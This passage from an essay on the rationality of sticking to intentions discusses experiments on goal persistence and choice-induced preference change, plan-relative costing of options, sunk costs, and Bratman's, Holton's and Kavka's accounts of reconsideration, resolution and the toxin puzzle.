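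Filtering is perhaps the more natural explanation here. Ana can persuade herself that a hall has bad acoustics, but the restaurants are just two squares on a grid, so people can find very little fault with them. To test this further, we need an experiment that measures how people respond as the alternatives get better or worse.

### Losing sensitivity to the alternatives

*Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024) uses a game in which players fill fishing nets. In each round, a player sees three offers, each a quantity of crab, octopus or fish, and adds one of them to the net. A net can hold only one kind of seafood, so switching to another kind means emptying it. Only a full net earns money. The quantities offered drift from round to round and occasionally rise or fall sharply.

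Suppose a net can hold 40 units and already contains 20 units of crab. If crab is on offer at 4 units a round, the player needs five more rounds to fill the net. If octopus then jumps to 14 units a round and stays there, the player could empty the net and fill it with octopus in three rounds.

The researchers compared thirty healthy volunteers with a computer model that simulated how the offers might develop and chose whichever kind of seafood should fill the net soonest. The model matched the volunteers' choices better than any of three simpler rules did. But the volunteers kept their current goal longer than the model would have, and this tendency grew stronger as the net filled. The model already took the contents of the net into account, so a sensible reluctance to waste a nearly full net doesn't explain the difference.

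Holton and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a player to switch goals, which they call temptation (an alternative improves) and frustration (the current goal gets worse). Both had less influence on what people did as the net filled up, but the influence of temptation declined more. This difference matters because, as Holton (2024) explains in *Mechanisms of Goal Commitment and Pursuit*, if people persist because they are attending to their goal, they should be slower to notice a good alternative than to notice that their own goal is failing.

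The team also measured attention. Between rounds, pictures of the three creatures flashed up for half a second, and players then clicked where each one had been. They knew that their accuracy would not affect the offers. They were faster and more accurate for the creature they were collecting, and their accuracy for that creature, but not for the other two, improved the longer they had been collecting it. The players with the largest advantage for their current goal also tended to hold on to goals the longest (rank correlation 0.50), even though the two measurements came from different sessions.

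In brain scans, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, tracked people's progress towards a full net even between decisions. This tracking was stronger in people who persisted more and in those whose attention favoured their goal more. As the net filled up, activity in the ventral striatum, a deeper region involved in choices based on value, stopped reflecting the value of the best alternative but still reflected the value of the current goal. The anterior cingulate cortex showed no significant loss of information about the alternative. The information was apparently still in the brain but had less influence on what people did.

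To test whether the vmPFC contributes to persistence, Holton and colleagues recruited 26 patients with brain damage, 23 of whom completed the study. The five with damage to the relevant part of the vmPFC persisted less than the other patients and did better at the game, filling a net in about 0.76 fewer rounds on average. They did no worse than healthy people of the same age, and they were not switching at random. Five patients is a very small group, but the researchers identified the region from both the scans and the pattern of damage.

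I would expect filtering and re-evaluation to affect choices in somewhat different ways, and a small calculation helps here. 

Suppose Ana marks every alternative down by 3 points. Options worth 10 and 20 now seem worth 7 and 17, so a 10-point improvement still counts for 10 points. If she barely attends to alternatives, the same improvement may count for only 2 or 3. The volunteers behaved more like the second case, since changes in the alternatives made less and less difference to them. This favours filtering but doesn't prove it, because someone who halved the value of every alternative would also respond less to improvements, and nobody asked the volunteers how good they thought the alternatives were.

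If this is filtering, it is more gradual than the filter in the 1988 design, which either lets an option through or blocks it. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer and others have proposed that people first deliberate and then, in a separate phase, carry out what they have decided. Holton and colleagues object that if the phases were entirely separate, it would be unclear how people ever abandon a goal. Attention can vary in strength, so a person can concentrate on one goal and still notice an exceptional alternative.

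### Liking the chosen thing more

The best-known evidence that people re-evaluate options after choosing comes from a 1956 experiment by the psychologist Jack Brehm. He asked women to rate a set of household goods, let each of them choose one of two to keep, and then asked them to rate everything again. On average, the chosen item's rating rose and the rejected item's fell, especially when the first ratings had been close. Brehm proposed that people feel uncomfortable about the good points of what they gave up and the bad points of what they took, and change their opinions to reduce this discomfort.

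Psychologists had used versions of this design for decades when Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that it can produce the same result even if nobody's preferences have changed. This happens because ratings are imprecise and a choice gives further information about what a person liked all along.

Suppose Ana's true liking is 7 for a toaster and 5 for a lamp, but each rating she gives is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. One time in four, she rates both at 6. An experimenter looking for a close choice picks these two, and Ana takes the toaster because she likes it more. When she rates them again, her ratings average 7 and 5. The gap has grown from 0 to 2 on average, so choosing the toaster seems to have made her like it more.

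One way to address this problem is to have a second group rate everything twice before choosing. If the gap between their ratings of the options they later choose and reject widens, the choice can't be the cause, because they haven't made it yet. Chen and Risen found that the gap widened even in this group. Subtracting that increase from the increase among people who chose after the first rating gives the effect of choosing. For example, if the gap grew by 2.6 points in people who chose after the first rating and by 2 in people who chose after both, the choice would account for only 0.6 points.

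A 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman and colleagues combined studies whose designs avoided this flaw, and still found a moderate effect of choice on preference. So people do seem to re-evaluate things after choosing them, though we can't tell from Brehm's original results by how much.

Even a small change in preference could tip a close decision like Ana's, but it would not explain why someone turned down a far better option. These experiments also mostly concern things people have just chosen, with no plan to carry out over time. They support the claim that choosing can change preferences, but they don't show that this is why Cheng's players went back to their original restaurant. Filtering and re-evaluation could both happen in the same person, and an experiment that measured attention, ratings and persistence together would better test how much each contributes.

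### Switching costs, habit and appearances

Changing restaurants took no extra key presses, but it did require a new plan, and the players may have persisted to avoid making one. Cheng and colleagues doubt that planning was much of a burden on an empty grid. They also cite an experiment by Chu and Schulz that required hardly any planning. Adults and children aged four to six saw cartoons of two good deeds, such as helping a hungry kitten or a lost one, and tended to stick to the deed they had chosen even when it later became the harder one.

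The crossroads results also count against this explanation. If planning for one restaurant is easier than planning for two, players should have preferred the fixed path from the beginning, but at the start they avoided it. People may still avoid replanning because it takes some effort. That would be largely compatible with filtering, since Bratman's main reason for thinking that agents should filter is that it saves the effort of deliberation.

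Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *The development of commitment*, gave the Pac-Man game to 25 five-year-olds and 25 six-year-olds. When the two dots were equally far away, the six-year-olds chose the old dot 58.4 per cent of the time, close to the adults' 59.8 per cent. The five-year-olds chose it only 41.6 per cent of the time, so they tended to go for the new one. Zhai and colleagues argue that avoiding a change of direction can't explain the older children's preference, because the new dot appeared before they had moved towards the old one. This rules out extra steps as the explanation, but not the mental effort of dropping a plan.

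Almost all the children also did a separate task that measured how much they used a cue to prepare for what came next. Those who used the cue more tended to stick to the leftover dot more often. The correlation was modest, at 0.40, but it fits with Holton's evidence that people who persist direct their attention towards their goal.

Habit is a less promising explanation. In the standard test for habit, which Holton describes, an animal learns to press a lever for food and the experimenter then lets it eat its fill. If it keeps pressing for food it no longer wants, the action has become a habit. Habits of this kind develop through repetition, but Cheng's players saw a new map in each round, and after the drift they had to find a route from a different square. In the fishing game, the three creatures changed places on the screen between rounds, so pressing the same button would not have kept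 a player on the same goal. People may still have a general habit of finishing what they start, but that would be a habit of not reconsidering, which Bratman thinks people normally rely on.

The wish to appear consistent has much more support. In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues repeated the rigged drift in four social settings, with fifty people in each.

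| Setting | Share who went to the original restaurant | Average extra steps in the rigged round |
|---|---|---|
| Alone in a private room | 56% | 1.24 |
| Alone at the game, with someone reading a book nearby | 86% | 1.88 |
| Sharing the board with a computer agent they took for a person | 88% | 1.88 |
| Sharing the board with another person | 92% | 2.48 |

Persistence rose by 30 percentage points when a person with a book sat diagonally behind the player, even though that person did not watch the screen. Players who shared a board also tended to avoid the other player's restaurant, although the experimenters had told them it didn't matter if both chose the same one. When a player and the computer agent headed for the same restaurant at the same moment, the player stuck to that choice only 77 per cent of the time, compared with about 97 per cent when one of them had shown their destination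 first. People apparently give up a goal more readily to keep out of someone's way than to save themselves two steps.

But concern for appearances can't easily explain why 56 per cent persisted when they were alone. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, since the same people ended up at the worse restaurant only 1.8 per cent of the time in the nine earlier rounds. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people learn to commit in front of others and then imagine an observer when they are alone. This would explain the result, but it makes the theory hard to test, since persistence in public and in private would both count as evidence for it. A better test might be to vary how much people care about seeming consistent and see whether their persistence in private changes too.

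### Whether the chosen goal became better

None of these experiments shows that committing to a goal made it more worth pursuing. In the restaurant game, the rewards did not change when players made up their minds, and the drift made the original restaurant the worse choice by two steps. In the fishing game, the patients who persisted less filled their nets sooner than other patients did. Both research teams think that commitment may be useful in ordinary life, where it saves thought and makes people easier to predict. Those benefits would be a good reason to have the tendency, but they would not make octopus less valuable to a player who had started on crab.

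Preference change is a slightly harder case. If choosing a record makes Ana enjoy playing it more, the choice has made the record better for her, but only by changing her tastes, and a friend's enthusiasm could have done the same. She might also rate the record higher without enjoying it more, and rating a toaster higher wouldn't change the toast it makes.

Some of the players who went back to their original restaurant may well have valued finishing what they had started, which could have made that restaurant the better option for them. But their persistence can't be the only evidence that they valued this. If whatever people choose counts as best for them because they chose it, no experiment could ever find anyone sticking to a worse option, and we couldn't learn from the players' behaviour whether commitment adds value.

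## How existing plans change the costs and benefits of a new option

Nobody disputes that a decision can change what is worth doing by changing the facts, as when Ana bought a train ticket that she couldn't return. A decision also affects what she will do later, which can change how much time, money or effort other options take.

Suppose Ana sees a tie that her father would like. It is worth 15 to her and costs 8, but the shop is in the centre of town, and getting there costs another 10 in fares and time. If she went just for the tie, she would lose 3. But she already plans to go into town on Tuesday to collect a coat from a repairer, so she will spend the 10 whether or not she buys the tie. Buying it therefore gains her 7.

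### Costing an option against a plan

Martha Pollack, who helped design the 1988 architecture, later worked on this kind of calculation with the philosopher John Horty. Standard decision theory evaluates options in isolation, according to Horty and Pollack (2001), in *Evaluating new options in the context of existing plans*, whereas their agent evaluates an option against the plans it already has. The cost of an option $o$ in the context of a plan $P$ is the cost of the two together minus the cost of the plan alone:

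$$\text{cost}(o \text{ given } P) = \text{cost}(o \text{ and } P) - \text{cost}(P).$$

For the tie, that is 18 − 10, or 8.

Plans can also make an option more expensive. *Agents for Dynamic Plan Management* (Pollack, 2001) gives the example of someone who has to catch an afternoon plane and hasn't chosen between a taxi and a cheaper shuttle van. A lunchtime meeting then comes up for the same day. If it is at the office and likely to run late, going to it may mean missing the van and paying for the taxi. If it is at an airport hotel, it adds little travel because the traveller is going that way anyway.

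Suppose the van costs 15 each way and the taxi 40, while the meeting is worth 18 and takes 5 in effort. The plan to catch the plane is unfinished, so we can take its cost to be that of the cheapest way to complete it, 15. Meeting over lunch at the office raises the total to 45, which is 40 for the taxi plus 5 in effort. The cost of this option in context is the increase, 30.

| Where the meeting is | Net gain with no other plans | Net gain with a plane to catch |
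|---|---|---|
| At the office | 13 | −12 |
| At an airport hotel | −17 | 13 |

Both meetings are compatible with catching the plane, so a filter would let both through to deliberation. The plan also affects how the two compare during deliberation, which filtering alone does not do.

Pollack and Horty developed an "anytime" algorithm for these calculations, which can give a usable answer whenever the agent has to stop. A rough answer is often enough. For example, once Ana knows the tie will cost her less than 15 in all, she can buy it without working out the exact figure.

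As with the train ticket, the intention itself adds nothing. Ana would gain the same 7 if her employer were sending her into town on Tuesday.

### Money already spent

Sunk costs are costs that an agent has paid and cannot recover. For example, a firm might be developing a product that will be worth 100 when finished. The work costs 80 in total, and the firm has spent 50. It could instead move its staff to another product, which would bring in 60 after all its remaining costs.

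Finishing the first product costs another 30 and nets 70, while switching nets 60, so the firm should continue. It should never have started the first product, which would have netted only 20 at the outset. If it had spent only 30 so far, with 50 still to pay, continuing would net 50 and it should switch. The two choices are equally good when 40 remains to be paid.

These comparisons all leave out past spending. The managers could subtract the 50 already spent from both options, giving 20 for continuing and 10 for switching, and the gap would still be 10. But if they subtract it only from continuing, by charging the first product its full cost of 80, they will compare 20 with 60 and abandon a product they should finish. They can also make the opposite mistake. With 30 spent and 50 left to pay, subtracting the 30 only from switching would give 50 for continuing and 30 for switching, so they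 would continue when they should stop.

When a firm finishes a product it should never have started, its reason may be that the product is already half-finished, rather than loyalty to its earlier decision. Another firm given the half-finished product would have the same reason to complete it.

### Cullity's three differences

In *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality*, Cullity (2008) describes three ways decisions can affect reasons. One involves the effort of reversing a mistake. In his example, he is standing in a supermarket queue when he realises that the toothpaste in his basket costs 5 cents more than a better brand. Going back may no longer be worth the trouble, in which case he has most reason to buy the toothpaste he should not have chosen. His decision explains how he came to be in the queue, but the effort of going back is his reason to stay there.

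A decision can also matter when no option is better than the rest. Cullity is choosing between holidays in Tasmania and Melbourne, and neither is better. He decides on Tasmania, and the next day someone offers him spare tourist maps. It seems clear that he now has a reason to take the map of Tasmania but not the one of Melbourne.

On his account, he at first has sufficient reason to go to either Tasmania or Melbourne, and a decisive reason not to go to both. That decisive reason still applies after he has chosen, so if he is going to Tasmania, he no longer has sufficient reason to go to Melbourne or to take a map of it. He calls the decision a second-order reason because it is a reason why Melbourne's attractions are no longer enough, not a reason to go to Tasmania.

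This argument assumes that he will act on his decision unless he changes it. If he has decided on Tasmania but is never going to get round to it, he still has sufficient reason to go to Melbourne, though Cullity thinks he no longer has sufficient reason to choose to go there. Cullity admits that this is an odd situation. It also suggests that, in the original example, his decision matters mainly because it means he will go to Tasmania.

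The remaining kind of case concerns groups. Suppose the tenants in Ana's building vote, by a fair procedure, to build a bicycle shed when they ought to have repaired the roof. Cullity holds that fairness can require a group to respect the outcome of such a process even when the outcome is mistaken. The decision then really is a reason to build the shed, but only because fairness gives the tenants a further reason to do what they decided. Ana decided on her visit alone, with no vote to respect. (Whether her intention could still be a reason of its own is a separate dispute.)

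### A plan the agent could still cancel

The firm cannot recover the 50 it has already spent. Ana can still cancel her trip on Tuesday, though, and the tie is a bargain only if she goes.

Suppose that having the coat back is worth 12 to her, and on Monday the repairer offers to deliver it for 1.

| What Ana does | Net value |
|---|---|
| Goes into town and collects the coat | 2 |
| Goes into town, collects the coat and buys the tie | 9 |
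| Stays at home and has the coat delivered | 11 |

If she makes the trip, buying the tie still gains her 7, the difference between the first two rows. But she should stay at home, which would give her 11. If she treats the trip as fixed, she will correctly conclude that she should buy the tie while she is there, and she will end up with 9.

An agent that evaluates options one at a time can also miss a good plan. Suppose there is no coat, but a shop next door to the tie shop has a book that is worth 14 to Ana and costs 8. Going into town just for the tie would lose her 3, and going just for the book would lose her 4. With no trip planned, she rejects both because she doesn't evaluate them together, although a single trip for both would gain her 3. If she had rashly decided to buy the book, the tie would then have looked worth buying, and the trip would have been worthwhile.

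The dependence on a plan is more troubling when the plan is immoral. In *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, White imagines Carla, who is committed to destroying the reputation of an innocent man, Ralph. Suppose Carla plans to break into Ralph's office to plant forged letters, and a charity in the same building keeps money worth 8 to her in a cash box. The effort and risk of breaking in just for the money would be 10. If she is already in the building, taking it adds only 1, so in context she gains 7, just as Ana does with the tie.

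Carla's plan to be in the building makes the theft easier for her, but the charity loses the same amount either way. Even apart from that loss, she can't justify taking the money by pointing out that she will be there anyway, because she shouldn't be there and can still stay at home.

### Whether a prediction can justify the means

White discusses the closely related problem of whether intending an end helps to justify taking the means to it. On one view it does not, because the reasons for an end are also reasons for the means. A parent who ought to see that her child is educated ought to enrol the child in school, even if she doesn't intend to educate her. Carla has no reason to spread rumours about Ralph, however determined she is to achieve the end they would serve.

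This view faces a problem when there are two good ends and time for only one. White could spend the afternoon with his friend Gilly, who lives to the north across a river, or see a Van Gogh exhibition to the south. If he intends to see the exhibition, crossing the river is a waste of time. But the view implies that he still has a reason to cross, because he has sufficient reason to see Gilly and crossing is the only way to do it. White thinks this can't be right, because a reason should not count in favour of something pointless.

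Cullity finds arguments of this kind unconvincing. If someone is not going to do something, deciding to do it is as pointless as taking the means to it, but we don't conclude that there is no reason to decide to do it. People can't get rid of their reasons by ignoring them. He would presumably say that there is a reason to cross the river, but normally no reason to cross it and then not see Gilly.

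Niko Kolodny and John Brunero have proposed a different solution, in which an intention matters as evidence of what the agent will do later. A step towards a good end is worth taking only if it has some chance of helping to bring the end about, and someone who intends the end is much more likely to take the remaining steps. In Kolodny's version, the strength of the reason for a step depends on both the reason for the end and how likely the step is to help bring it about. Someone who intends to see some paintings instead has little reason to cross the river, because crossing is unlikely to lead to an afternoon with Gilly.

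White objects that people could then strengthen their reasons for taking the means to an end just by choosing it, even if they chose badly. In Ana's original decision, the concert was worth 8 to her and the visit 7. Suppose she decides on the visit, and then has a 90 per cent chance of completing it if she walks to the station but only a 10 per cent chance of hearing the band if she walks towards the hall. If we simply multiply value by probability, her reason to walk to the station has a strength of 0.9 × 7, or 6.3, and her reason to walk to the hall has a strength of 0.1 × 8, or 0.8. If she had decided on the concert and the probabilities were swapped, the strengths would be 0.7 and 7.2. Once she has decided on the visit, her reason to walk to the hall would be the stronger one only if the concert were worth more than 63.

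White argues that whether an end is worth choosing depends partly on what the agent must do to achieve it. If choosing the end also strengthened the case for those steps, she couldn't compare her options without already knowing which one she would choose. White accepts that intentions are good evidence of what people will do, but he objects to an agent relying on that evidence to decide whether she has sufficient reason to take the means to an end she intends.

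### Reasons to act for the sake of an end

White proposes that if someone has a reason to pursue an end, and a certain step is necessary for it, then they have a reason to take that step in order to achieve that end, not simply a reason to take the step. Suppose a man has a reason to visit Gilly and must walk north to do so. He then has a reason to walk north in order to visit Gilly, whatever he actually intends. He has no reason to walk north in order to see the exhibition, and if he walks north for that purpose, he is not doing what he has reason to do.

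He compares this with a meeting that starts at nine, which gives you a reason to arrive shortly before nine. Anyone who does so also arrives before noon, but you wouldn't be acting on that reason if you arrived at eleven. The proposal also explains why some excuses fail. Suppose someone could justify missing an important protest by visiting his mother in hospital. If he stays at home to watch *Seinfeld* instead, he can't defend himself by saying that going to the protest would have prevented him from visiting her.

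The intention still has a role because it determines which question the agent is trying to answer. Someone who has decided to go to the exhibition is asking which way to walk, and north is the wrong answer. This is Bratman's idea that plans frame deliberation. It lets White say that walking north is a mistake in action as well as a clash between the person's attitudes.

A case described by Judith Jarvis Thomson raises an objection. A dying patient in great pain wants a drug that will relieve the pain but also kill him, and his doctor would give it to him out of revenge. Thomson thinks that whether the doctor may give it depends on the patient's condition and wishes, not on her motive. It would be strange if her spite meant there was no reason to give him the drug. White replies that, whatever the doctor intends, she has a reason to give the drug in order to relieve his pain, and that if she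 gives it purely for revenge, she doesn't do what she had reason to do.

Defenders of the predictive view have a good reply to White's main argument. The figures of 6.3 and 0.8 measure how much a single step is likely to achieve, given what Ana will probably do next, but they don't show that she should keep to the visit. If she can still choose either course and follow it through, she should compare 7 with 8 and go to the concert, regardless of the prediction.

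Ana does need a prediction when she can't count on herself to follow through. Suppose she knows that if she sets off for the hall, she will feel guilty halfway and turn back, too late for either the concert or the train. Going to the concert would be best and is possible, so on White's account she has a reason to walk to the hall to hear the band. White could reply that this is not a reason to walk halfway and turn back. But she has to decide now whether to set off, and for that she needs to know how the walk will end. Cullity's proviso about Tasmania supports this, since a decision that won't lead to action leaves the reasons for going to Melbourne in place.

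The tie is a slightly different case because buying it isn't a means to collecting the coat. When Ana says that she will be in town anyway, she isn't using her intention to support itself, and while she has no reason to doubt the trip, she can reasonably value the tie at 7. Once the repairer offers to deliver, she should compare whole courses of action, including staying at home. Carla should have made that comparison from the start. Her prediction that she will be in the building may be accurate, but only because she has not given up a plan that she ought to give up.

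## When to keep a decision that no longer looks best

After Ana decides to visit her friend, she may learn things that make the visit look worse: rain is forecast, the fare goes up, and she sees the poster. If she dropped the plan whenever it no longer looked best, she would have to decide again on Saturday morning, and deciding on Wednesday would have achieved nothing. But she would be stubborn to keep the plan no matter what she learned.

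Donald Davidson compared an intention about the future to an interim report on what the agent judges desirable given her current beliefs. In his view, she has no general reason to act on the intention if those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Bratman (1992), in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, objects that this ignores the benefits of stability. He agrees that some discoveries force an agent to reconsider, as when Ana learns that no trains are running. Others, such as learning that her friend is baking a cake, only confirm her decision.

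A discovery is harder to handle when it might change the agent's mind. Bratman imagines that he has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds, when he arrives, that the tickets cost more than he expected, or that a string quartet is playing nearby. As with Rosie's spare tubes, the gain from switching may not justify the effort of deliberating. Deliberating tends to take more effort after a decision, because he will have fitted other plans around the theatre and would have to check the quartet against them.

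### Judging the habit by its results

Bratman assesses reconsideration at two tiers. At the upper tier, we ask whether a habit of reconsidering, or of not reconsidering, can be expected to satisfy the agent's rational desires well enough over the long run. At the lower tier, we judge a particular case by whether it came from a habit that passes this test. If it was reasonable for Ana to decide on the visit, and reasonable habits have kept her from reopening the question, then it is reasonable for her to catch the train, whether or not the visit is still her best option.

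A habit of sticking to plans has benefits besides saving time. Bratman points out that people are more willing to arrange lunch with someone who rarely reconsiders such plans. An author can also more easily justify the sacrifices she makes early in writing a book if she knows she is unlikely to abandon it.

Suppose that reconsidering a decision took Ana no time or effort, and that she would gain 25 units of value over a year by switching whenever something better came up. If her friends knew she did this and therefore left her out of three trips worth 10 units each, she would lose 30 units. She would then be 5 units better off with a firmer habit of keeping her decisions.

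### Smart's objection and Bratman's reply

But on one Saturday that year, Ana might see that switching would gain her 4 units and that none of her friends would ever find out. Her only reason for having the firm habit is that it benefits her, and this time it clearly doesn't.

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised this problem for rule utilitarianism, which judges rules by their consequences and acts by whether they follow the rules. Suppose a rule of keeping promises has the best results overall, but someone on a desert island has made a promise to a dying person, and breaking it would do more good. Smart called keeping such a promise "superstitious rule-worship".

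Bratman restricts the two-tier account to cases in which the agent can't easily see that she should change her plan. If it is obvious to Ana that switching would be worth the trouble, and she has no special reason to distrust her own judgement, she has to reconsider, whatever her habits are. Bratman could also reply that a good habit would include an exception for obvious cases like this, but he doesn't rely on that, because a habit without the exception might sometimes do better in the long run.

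This answers Smart, but it gives up some of the benefits of a firm habit. Friends who know that Ana will drop them whenever a better offer is obvious may still leave her out of their trips. Bratman thinks such cases are unusual, because in a complicated life abandoning a plan is seldom obviously best. That is more plausible for a plan to write a book than for a plan for a free Saturday.

He suspects that people designing an artificial planner may not need the restriction. They can choose whichever general strategy of reconsideration works well enough and build it in, without justifying each of the system's actions separately. Smart's objection is aimed at agents who try to justify both their rules and their particular acts, so a machine that did this would presumably face it too.

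### Temptation and the shift in judgement

The exception for distrusting one's own judgement matters most in cases of temptation. Suppose a woman resolves to watch one episode and then work on a paper. When the episode ends, she may think she will write better after a longer break.

The philosopher Richard Holton calls this judgement shift. Bruxvoort (2023) explains in *Resolution and Resolve* that Holton thinks temptation often works by corrupting people's judgement, not simply by overpowering it. If the viewer now judges that another episode would be best, she can't rely on that judgement to get her to turn the television off. Holton also thinks people's valuations change because they are aware they are likely to give in. The viewer's sudden belief in long breaks would then result partly from her weakening resolve.

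On his account, a resolution consists of two intentions. The viewer intends to work, and she also intends not to let that first intention be deflected. The second intention helps by keeping the question closed, so that she doesn't act on her new, more favourable view of the alternative. It doesn't give her a new reason to work, and the resolution fails if that view leads her to reconsider.

Alida Liberman objects that the second intention should give way to the same temptation as the first. She argues that if the viewer seems to have a strong reason to watch another episode, the viewer also seems to have an equally strong reason to intend to watch it, then to reconsider her intention to work, and so to reconsider her intention not to reconsider. Liberman proposes that a resolution combines an intention with a desire not to reconsider it, and that this desire comes from wanting to be the kind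 of person who carries out her plans.

Bruxvoort doubts that a desire will withstand temptation any better. Temptation gives the viewer reasons to give in, and makes some of them so prominent that she can't weigh them fairly against her wish to be effective. Being effective also doesn't require keeping every resolution, since a runner who follows her training plan too rigidly is likely to injure herself or burn out. Bruxvoort concludes that a resolution can't simply hold off temptation, and that the most rational way to resist it is to develop a character that isn't tempted.

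Her proposal doesn't help someone who is already tempted. The objection also assumes too quickly that someone with an apparent reason to reconsider will do so. The viewer can notice how much she wants to know what happens next and still turn the television off before weighing that desire against the paper. How often people manage this is an empirical question, and Bruxvoort says the same about the usefulness of resolutions in general.

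The viewer may also have a good reason to discount what she now thinks. If she knew at six o'clock that by nine she would believe she needed a longer break, that belief is poor evidence that she needs one. Bratman's exception then applies, and if she remembers at nine what she knew earlier, she can keep to her plan even though abandoning it seems obviously better.

A person can be tempted without being mistaken about anything. In an example from Bratman that Bruxvoort quotes, a woman enjoys fine beer and also enjoys reading after dinner, but she can't concentrate on her book after more than one beer. Before dinner, she prefers one beer and the book. After the first beer, she prefers a second, and after dinner she prefers the book again. She knows all this in advance, and her preference for a second beer doesn't feel compulsive to her. If it is rational for her to stop at one, that can't be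 because she has misjudged the beer.

### A prize for an intention

Many philosophers think the agent should keep to her plan. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) invented a case that makes it hard to explain why without also defending some very strange behaviour.

Suppose a billionaire shows Ana a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be paid or withheld before the afternoon.

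Ana accepts, planning to take the money and leave the toxin alone. She then realises that if this is still her plan at midnight, she won't intend to drink it. Planning to form the intention and change her mind in the morning doesn't work either, because she would still be planning not to drink it. She could make herself drink it by promising someone else that she would, or by signing a contract to give all her money to a political party she dislikes if she didn't, but the billionaire's terms rule out such arrangements. They also rule out hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts.

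If Ana would pay $1,000 to avoid the illness, these are the possible results:

| | She drinks the toxin | She doesn't drink it |
|---|---|---|
| She intended to at midnight | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| She didn't intend to | −$1,000 | $0 |

Intending to drink the toxin is worth a million dollars to her whether or not she drinks it, and drinking it costs her $1,000 whether or not she intended to. Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, suggests that one could also reverse the case, so that she gets the million only if she drinks the toxin without intending to. Drinking it would then be valuable, but intending to drink it would prevent her from getting the money.

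Most people who consider the original offer think Ana can't form the intention to drink, or would find it extremely difficult. Kavka's explanation is that intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. Ana has an excellent reason to intend to drink, but no reason to drink and a good reason not to. If an intention were just a command she gave herself, she could wait until midnight and give it.

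Heuer (2018), in *Reasons to Intend*, compares intention with belief. Someone might get an attractive job if she believed that a certain politician was competent, but she can't adopt the belief for that reason. She needs evidence. Similarly, Ana needs a reason to drink the toxin before she can intend to. Philosophers sometimes call the million dollars a "state-given" reason, because it comes from the value of being in the state of intending, whatever the value of the act.

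Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, explains this differently. He thinks nobody can form an intention while expecting that, when the time comes to act, having formed it will make no difference to what they should do. Ana expects her intention to make no such difference by the afternoon. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, notes that philosophers still disagree about exactly what stops her from forming the intention.

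Mele (2021), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, points out that if a reason for intending could produce an intention that then led to the act, someone could act intentionally with no reason for the act itself. This would conflict with the view of many philosophers, who have defined an intentional act as one that the agent does for a reason.

### The case for drinking it

David Gauthier thinks that Ana can rationally intend to drink the toxin and then rationally drink it. Under his test, mentioned earlier as a possible defence of Bratman's planning agent, drinking is rational if carrying out her commitment leaves her better off than making none would have. Drinking leaves her with $999,000, and without the commitment she would have had nothing. The million she would have if she poured the toxin away is not part of the comparison.

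The test doesn't require Ana to carry out every plan she has made. MacIntosh (2022), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing*, reports Gauthier's view that it is never rational to act on an intention if one expects to end up worse off than if one had never formed it. If the billionaire goes bankrupt overnight and can't pay her, Ana shouldn't drink the toxin.

Edward McClennen reaches a similar conclusion, which he calls resolute choice. In his version of the puzzle, the machine also tests whether Ana will be able to carry out her plan the next day, so she can't get the million without getting ill. Bratman quotes McClennen's argument that Bratman's own account should lead her to drink. Bratman holds that stable intentions are valuable partly because they help people coordinate with their future selves. Tonight Ana wants to be someone who will drink the toxin tomorrow, but by tomorrow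 afternoon drinking it will do her no good. McClennen argues that a firm policy of carrying out her plans would solve this problem and get her the million.

Bratman replies that this argument needs the unrestricted two-tier view. By the afternoon, Ana will clearly see that she is better off not drinking, and she will have no reason to distrust that judgement. On his restricted view, she must then reconsider, and she should weigh only what can still happen, which is a painless afternoon or a painful one.

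In their response to Bratman, DeHelian and McClennen deny that resolute choice depends on the unrestricted view. They argue that it is an alternative way of thinking about plans, that it also makes Smart's problem less serious, and that Bratman could adopt it without giving up his central account of intention. They also see no need for separate standards for human and artificial planners. Under resolute choice, as Bratman reports it, an agent should stick to her plan only if her earlier and later selves can both reasonably expect to benefit from the policy. Tomorrow's Ana does benefit, since she is the one with the money. She isn't merely worshipping a rule, because she can point to what following it has done for her.

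When the time comes to drink the toxin, Ana will already have the money, whether or not she drinks. In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy rejects both Gauthier's argument and the suggestion that her intention works like a promise to herself. He denies that an act becomes rational simply because it was rational to intend it. Heuer makes a related objection to defences of resolution, arguing that if Ana is rational, knowing at midnight that she needn't drink the toxin to get the money should already prevent her from forming the intention.

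Gauthier and McClennen can fairly point out that their kind of agent ends up $999,000 richer than Bratman's. This shows that Ana would be better off as someone who carries out such plans. If a pill could make her one, she would have a good reason to take it, though the billionaire would presumably forbid that too. But it doesn't show that she has any reason to drink the toxin once she has been paid, because she gets the million for her disposition and her intention, and drinking still costs her $1,000.

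### Looking back without regret

Bratman wants an account on which the diner stops at one beer and Ana leaves the toxin alone. He accepts what Holton calls the linking principle, which says roughly that a rational agent doesn't settle on a plan she thinks she should rationally abandon when the time comes. Many people combine this principle with the view that the rational choice depends on how the agent ranks her options when she acts. Together, the principle and this view give the right result for the toxin. But they also imply that the diner can't rationally plan to stop at one beer, because she knows that she will rank the second beer higher at dinner.

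One could instead go by how the agent ranked her options when she made the plan. The diner can then stop at one beer, but Ana has to drink the toxin, because at midnight she ranked the whole plan above getting nothing. Holton objects that this gives too little weight to people's agency when they act, and treats them like machines locked into a plan.

In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), Bratman adds what he calls the no-regret condition. It concerns how the agent will feel at the end of the plan. She should keep to a plan that she now prefers to abandon, other things being equal, if

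1. she will be glad that she kept to it, and
2. she would regret it if she didn't.

If the diner stops at one beer, she will be glad later, when she is reading her book. If she has a second, she will spend the evening regretting it. Both parts of the condition hold, so she should stop at one, even though at the table she would prefer another. She can foresee this before dinner, so the linking principle allows her to plan to stop at one.

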